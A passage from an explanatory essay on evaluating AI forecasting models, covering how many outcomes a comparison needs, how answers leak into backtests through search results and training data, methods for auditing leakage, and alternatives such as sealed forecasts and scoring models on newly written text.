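The entry for Cycle 26 follows from Karak's conclusion that nobody can reliably forecast a solar cycle before the previous one has peaked, and that the Sun's polar field is most informative around the minimum between the two cycles.

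If a question fails the third check, a tester can often replace it with one about a similar event that happens more often. The test could ask for next month's sunspot number instead of a solar cycle's peak, with SIDC's published prediction as the reference. Neighboring months have similar numbers, so a year would supply fewer than 12 independent outcomes, but still far more than the solar cycle does. The test could also ask about dwarf novae instead of T CrB. These are pairs of stars that flare up much more often and less violently. One of them, SS Cygni, brightens about every seven weeks, but too irregularly for a table to give the next date.

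## The cost of waiting, and whether tests on past events can replace it

Daily temperatures supply outcomes far faster than solar cycles or novae do, but a test on future temperatures can still take more than a year to tell two good forecasters apart. AI companies replace their models sooner than that. Tests on past events give results within hours, but answers can leak into them in ways that are hard to detect and even harder to measure.

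### What developers lose by waiting

By the time a slow test produces results, the model it tested is old. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first among four leading models in April of that year. By July, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.

Slow results also make it hard to improve a system. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes this problem from the perspective of a company that builds forecasting agents. A team that changes its prompt today won't know for months whether the change helped. By then the news, the questions and the competing systems have changed, and nobody can rerun the last season with the old prompt.

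In a backtest, the company could change only the agent software and hold everything else constant. It found that GPT-5.5's score improved by 0.009 when the model ran in OpenAI's own agent software, while the equivalent switch made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at the same effort setting. Such a small effect would probably have gone undetected in a live tournament with a few hundred questions.

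Training a model to forecast takes far more outcomes than testing one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained models on about 52,000 questions drawn from past news because waiting for new events was too slow (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025).

Waiting limits tests of long-range forecasts most. The last outcomes from ForecastBench's first round won't be known until 2034. Even for 90-day forecasts, a year contains only about four periods that don't overlap, however often the forecaster updates.

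### How many outcomes a comparison needs

To compare two forecasters, a tester can subtract one's Brier score from the other's on each question and average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of σ, the average over n independent questions has a standard error of σ/√n. To count as significant at the 5% level, the average must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that level, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives Δ = 2.8σ/√n, or

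n = (2.8σ/Δ)².

With a true difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, n is 28², or 784. If a group of weather stations yields two independent outcomes a day, the test takes 392 days.

These values are realistic. Suppose every question is an even bet, and one forecaster correctly says 50% while the other is always 10 percentage points off. The second forecaster's Brier score is 0.09 better than the first's when the error points toward the outcome and 0.11 worse when it points away. The average difference is 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.1. It therefore takes 784 outcomes to reliably detect that the second forecaster is worse.

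*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends doing such a calculation before running a test. It also recommends comparing models question by question, because some questions are hard for every model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's removes much of that shared variation.

The standard deviation depends on how differently the two systems forecast. In FutureSearch's comparison, its own system beat the best single-model agent by 0.010 (±0.003, approximately) over 1,810 questions, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.065. The margins Liptay and colleagues report imply larger values. The table shows how long a prospective test of each pair would take to detect a difference of 0.01.

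| Comparison | Standard deviation | Outcomes needed | Days, at two a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's system and the best single-model agent | 0.065 | 330 | 165 |
| The even-bet example | 0.10 | 784 | 392 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.13 | 1,400 | 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.18 | 2,600 | 1,300 |

Larger differences take much less time to detect. For the seven-day temperature questions in ForecastBench, a good weather forecast should beat a forecast based on climatology and the starting temperature by about 0.07. Even with a standard deviation of 0.3, showing this would take only 144 outcomes, or 72 days at two a day. Ranking nearly equal systems takes far longer. FutureSearch measured a difference of 0.0005 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. With a standard deviation of 0.1, confirming a difference that small would take about 314,000 outcomes,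 or 430 years at the same rate.

### Why fifty stations can count as two

If the score differences at m stations have an average correlation of ρ, the stations carry as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Fifty stations with a correlation of 0.49 therefore count as two. Adding 450 more with the same correlation raises that to only 2.04.

Ignoring such overlap makes results look much more certain than they are. Miller found that accounting for questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. A test with three times the standard error needs nine times as many questions to reach the same precision.

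Weather services face the same problem. *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (Geer, 2015) compared ECMWF's physics-based model with and without data from one satellite instrument. Errors in the five-day forecasts typically spanned at least 1,000 km, and one day's average error had a correlation of 0.6 with the next day's. But the difference in error between the two versions had a day-to-day correlation of only 0.07, so consecutive days provide nearly independent evidence in a paired comparison.

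Removing the instrument increased the average error in a measure of pressure patterns by 0.18 meters, and the differences in error had a standard deviation of 1.76 meters. By the formula above, detecting this increase reliably takes about 750 forecasts. At two forecasts a day, that is 375 days, close to the 392 days in the temperature example.

Instead of waiting that long, ECMWF reruns the model on past weather. Geer used 1,885 such forecasts, covering two and a half years. This kind of backtest is fairly safe because a physics-based model doesn't learn the outcomes from training data, as an AI model might. But it can still produce false results. Geer calculated that checking many scores across three experiments gives about a one-in-two chance of at least one.

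### Questions that reveal their own answers

A backtest can leak answers even if the model has never seen any text about the event, because the tester chooses questions knowing what happened. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the tester is scoring the question in 2025 can infer that the answer is no.

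In some published tests, the fact that a question has already been settled gives away its answer. One dataset contained questions settled by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could be settled so early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in another.

Questions written afterwards from news stories are worse, because news mostly covers things that happened. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated questions this way. Paleka and colleagues report that even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in them. They also estimate that more than 90% of the questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.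 They acknowledge that this judgment is subjective.

Natural records make this kind of leak easier to avoid. A tester can include every station on every day, since thermometers record ordinary days as well as heat waves. But a tester who writes questions from a list of famous storms will bring the leak back. Missing data can also bias the selection, because strong winds sometimes destroy the instruments that measure them. A test that uses only complete records may therefore leave out the worst storms.

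An open-ended question about a rare event can still give away its answer. Suppose a backtest in 2027 asks whether T Coronae Borealis will erupt by 2030. If the tester can already score the question, the answer must be yes, because a no could be scored only after the deadline.

### Search results from after the forecast date

Many backtests let a model search the web but limit the results to pages from before the forecast date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this limit on 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With Google's date filter, 41% of the questions returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer, and 71% returned at least one with a major clue. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the shares were 55% and 81%. These percentages are approximate because a language model checked for leaks,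 and it agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76% of a sample.

Updated pages caused some of the leaks. Other leaks would get past a filter that looks for mentions of later events. For a question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025, which revealed the answer because it listed no war.

The leaks greatly improved the forecasts. On 93 questions from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.24 when it received only clean pages and 0.11 when it received pages with strong or direct leaks. It did no better with clean pages than with no search results.

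Even without search, the instructions a company adds to its chatbot can include facts from after the model's training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the instructions for a version of Claude with a November 2024 cutoff mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration. Stated cutoffs are also unreliable, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months between the cutoff and the first test question.

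### Bench to the Future and its stored web pages

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) avoids live search by pairing each question with tens of thousands of relevant web pages, saved when the question was written. After the outcome is known, a model can research the question using only these pages, and the tester can score its forecast at once. The paper reports results comparable to those from live forecasts on open questions.

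The second edition, by Liptay and colleagues, has 1,417 questions from October 2025, with an average of about 10,100 stored pages each. Most are about politics, economics and the courts, but some are about extreme weather. Liptay and colleagues say the test can detect differences in Brier score of 0.004. This can only be true for systems that make similar forecasts, since their comparison of two versions of Gemini had a margin of error of ±0.007.

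A third edition had 1,907 questions when FutureSearch described it, and the company's leaderboard now lists 2,386. One complete run cost about $2,000, or more than $6,000 with the newest models at their highest settings. FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can tune its system too closely to a test it uses repeatedly, and the company relies on live tournaments for its final judgment.

Stored pages block most leaks through search, but they can't remove what a model learned in training. New models soon had training cutoffs later than the outcomes of the first edition's 299 questions. The second edition's questions had all resolved by December 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, seemed to be using knowledge of events after the forecast dates. Each edition therefore requires a wait for outcomes, and then allows quick tests only until new models' training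 data covers those outcomes.

The order of search results can also leak information, as it does in live search. El Lahib and colleagues note that the first edition sorted its stored pages by Google's current rankings.

Wang and colleagues' automated system can write and settle new questions for any past date, which makes it easier to replace expired ones. The first release had 287 questions, but only 54 had a Polymarket price for comparison. The three best agents scored slightly better than the market on those 54. But with a standard deviation of 0.1, a set that small is only enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.04 or more.

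### Clean models that fail the usual check

The usual check for memorized answers compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the older questions, the tester concludes that its training data contained the answers. Zhang and Stadie applied the same kind of comparison to five leading models, using prediction-market questions from ForecastBench. But they included only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so no model could have memorized the outcomes if those dates are right.

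One study split each model's questions at the median date and compared its Brier score with the human crowd's in each half. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the standard check would have wrongly concluded that answers had leaked to all four.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie limited every model to that period, from March to July 2026, all five gaps fell to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. This suggests that the gaps came from the length of the test periods rather than from leaks. It also supports the stated cutoffs, because a model trained on text from after its stated cutoff should have kept its advantage.

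The likely cause is recency. Even without leaks, a model's training data is more informative about the world just after its cutoff than about the world a year later. The data includes who is in office, which laws are pending and what the latest polls show. Dai and colleagues found that models predicted news events less accurately as their training data aged, even when they could look up articles.

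### Why scores alone cannot measure leakage

A backtest score combines skill, recency and leaked answers, and the last two both depend on the cutoff. Suppose a model has a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Three explanations fit the same forecasts and outcomes. The model might have scored 0.20 on the earlier questions without leaks, in which case leakage improved its score by 0.05. Its fresher knowledge of the earlier period might explain the whole gap, in which case leakage contributed nothing. Or the earlier questions might have been harder, so that the model would have scored, say, 0.30 without leaks, and leakage improved its score by 0.15.

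Zhang and Stadie prove that adding more questions never shrinks this uncertainty. In the example, the amount of leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.85, the gap between the observed score and the worst possible score. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because a leak could have made up for harder questions before the cutoff.

### Half a memory, three quarters of the gain

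Zhang and Stadie assume that a leak moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original one, and the Brier score squares it. If the honest penalty is b, the leak therefore reduces it by

b − (1 − w)²b = b·w(2 − w).

At w = 0.5, the penalty falls by 75%. For example, a model that would give an event a 30% chance without remembering the outcome has a penalty of 0.49 if the event happens. A vague memory that raises the forecast to 65% cuts the penalty to 0.12. Even at w = 0.3, the penalty falls by 51%.

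Under this formula, if a model would have forecast 95% without a leak and the event happened, perfect recall can improve the score by only 0.0025. The large gains come from surprising outcomes that the training text covered well, so the share of questions that leaked is a poor measure of how much leaks distort the score.

### A known cutoff or a clean comparison model

Measuring leakage requires some information from outside the backtest, which a reliable training cutoff date can supply. Without leakage, the model's error should rise gradually for later events. Memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error at that date is a sign of leakage. The jump measures only the leakage near the cutoff, and extending the estimate to earlier questions requires a further assumption about how error would change over time without leakage.

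The other option is to compare the tested model with a clean one, which has seen none of the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.14 on the earlier questions to 0.20 on the later ones, while the clean model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.23. The tested model's score worsens by 0.02 more, so leakage improved its earlier score by that amount, and the corrected score is 0.16. The clean model does not have to forecast equally well, but if it is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, it will make leakage look larger than it is. Zhang and Stadie found an apparent leak of 0.055 in a Qwen model when they compared it with the old GPT-3.5-Turbo, but no significant leak when they used the better-matched GPT-5.

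To test both methods, they planted a leak. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including invented news stories about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's stories gave the outcomes. The leak improved the Brier score by about 0.01 on questions with one story and by 0.063 on those with 64. It helped about 13 times as much on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

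The cutoff method detected the planted leak but overestimated it, showing a jump of 0.052 when the true average gain was 0.024. This was partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The model learned to lean toward "no", which made its forecasts worse after the cutoff and enlarged the jump.

Among real models, the audit found a clear signal only for GPT-5.5, whose advantage over forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made in real time fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. This estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller, non-significant drop of 0.034. Zhang and Stadie found no significant drop for three other models, but these tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 or more. Leading forecasters often differ by 0.01, so an undetected leak could easily change their ranking.

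### What carries over to weather and earthquakes

Zhang and Stadie left ForecastBench's weather questions out of their main analysis, so their measurements don't show how much past weather data models have memorized. Their proof applies to any score with fixed limits, and the three-quarters rule applies to any Brier score, but recency works differently for natural events.

Recent training data should matter much less for forecasting daily weather than for forecasting politics, because the weather in May barely helps predict a particular day in November. A language model without tools should therefore do about as well as climatology, adjusted for the warming trend, on any day more than a few weeks after its last data. If it clearly beats climatology on individual days before its cutoff but not on later ones, it has probably memorized the earlier weather. Climatology can thus serve as the clean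 comparison model, and it takes almost no compute. The tester should compare the same months on both sides of the cutoff because some seasons are harder to predict. Finding no such gap would not rule out every leak, since a storm's name in the prompt could still elicit memorized details.

Earthquake forecasts depend strongly on recent events. If a model's training data includes a large earthquake just before the cutoff, the model can reasonably forecast aftershocks in the following weeks. The aftershock model ETAS, fitted to earlier data and run on the catalogue as it stood at the cutoff, would be a suitable comparison because its forecasts respond to recent earthquakes in a similar way. But one aftershock sequence near the cutoff could create or hide a jump, and large earthquakes are too rare to average this out.

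Rare events such as large earthquakes leak most because they are surprising and widely reported. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about earthquakes that each have a 1% chance, and ten of them happen. A forecaster who always says 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0099, where lower is better. If a model has partly memorized those ten earthquakes and gives each about 50%, while giving the rest 1%, its score falls to 0.0026. The leak alone gives the model a skill of 0.74 relative to the constant forecast.

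Specialized weather models are easier to audit than language models. Their developers choose the training years, so the cutoff is exact. They can also train an otherwise identical model without the test period, which would be the ideal comparison. Few outsiders could do the same for a leading language model, and removing the test period's news from its training data would make it a different model. A weather or earthquake backtest still needs the measurements as they stood on the forecast date.

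### Short horizons and more stations

Testers can also get the first results of a prospective test sooner by asking about tomorrow instead of next season, but they still need the same number of outcomes. At two independent outcomes a day, a comparison that needs 784 outcomes still takes 392 days. The results are also weak evidence of how well a model makes longer forecasts, which may depend on different skills.

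Adding distant stations helps more. Land covers about 150 million square kilometers, enough for 150 areas of 1,000 by 1,000 km. If a worldwide network supplied even 20 independent outcomes a day, the 392-day test would take 40 days, but it would cover only part of one season. In Geer's data, five-day forecast errors for the northern hemisphere ranged from about 20 meters in summer to 65 in winter. A model that wins in October may not win in January, and a 40-day test can't cover both months, however many stations it uses.

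### Sealed forecasts and frozen models

Sealed forecasts let developers collect evidence while they work on other things. A developer first publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing a new model's forecasts, then releases the file once the outcomes are known. The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise someone could easily guess a short list of percentages by trying every possibility.

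A fingerprint proves that a file existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. Someone could fingerprint 1,024 files covering every possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, then reveal only the one that turned out to be entirely correct. An independent registry that limits each entrant to one file would prevent this.

Sealing forecasts doesn't shorten the wait for a new model's first results, and nobody can go back and test a different prompt. But old sealed forecasts can be useful as clean references. For example, the signal for GPT-5.5 depended on ForecastBench having kept earlier models' forecasts.

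A model with downloadable weights can be tested faster, because a tester can keep an unchanged copy. In December 2026, the tester could run a model released that January on ten months of weather that it can't have seen in training. The tester must supply only data from before each forecast date and choose the prompt without trying it on those months. This works only for older models whose developers have released the weights.

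### Scoring models on newly written text

The quickest alternative needs no events to happen after the test begins. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan and colleagues collect recently published text and measure how well a model predicts each next piece of it. If the model gave the correct next word a probability of one half, that word takes one bit to encode, and if it gave one eighth, the word takes three. This is the logarithmic score applied to words. The total number of bits, as a share of the text's original size, measures how far the model could compress the text, and lower is better.

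Researchers tested 80 models on 7,000 samples of news, fiction, scientific papers, code and other text from July 2026. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, compressed the text to 6% of its original size on average. Models that compressed technical text better tended to score higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions (rank correlation 0.88).

The method works only when a model's word probabilities are available, and Tan and colleagues limit it to base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. They also warn that new text may contain older material and that the samples lose their value as later models train on them.

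For weather, the main drawback is that the model predicts words instead of events. A news report about a storm usually gives the outcome in its first sentence. A model can then predict much of the remaining text even if it cannot forecast the storm.
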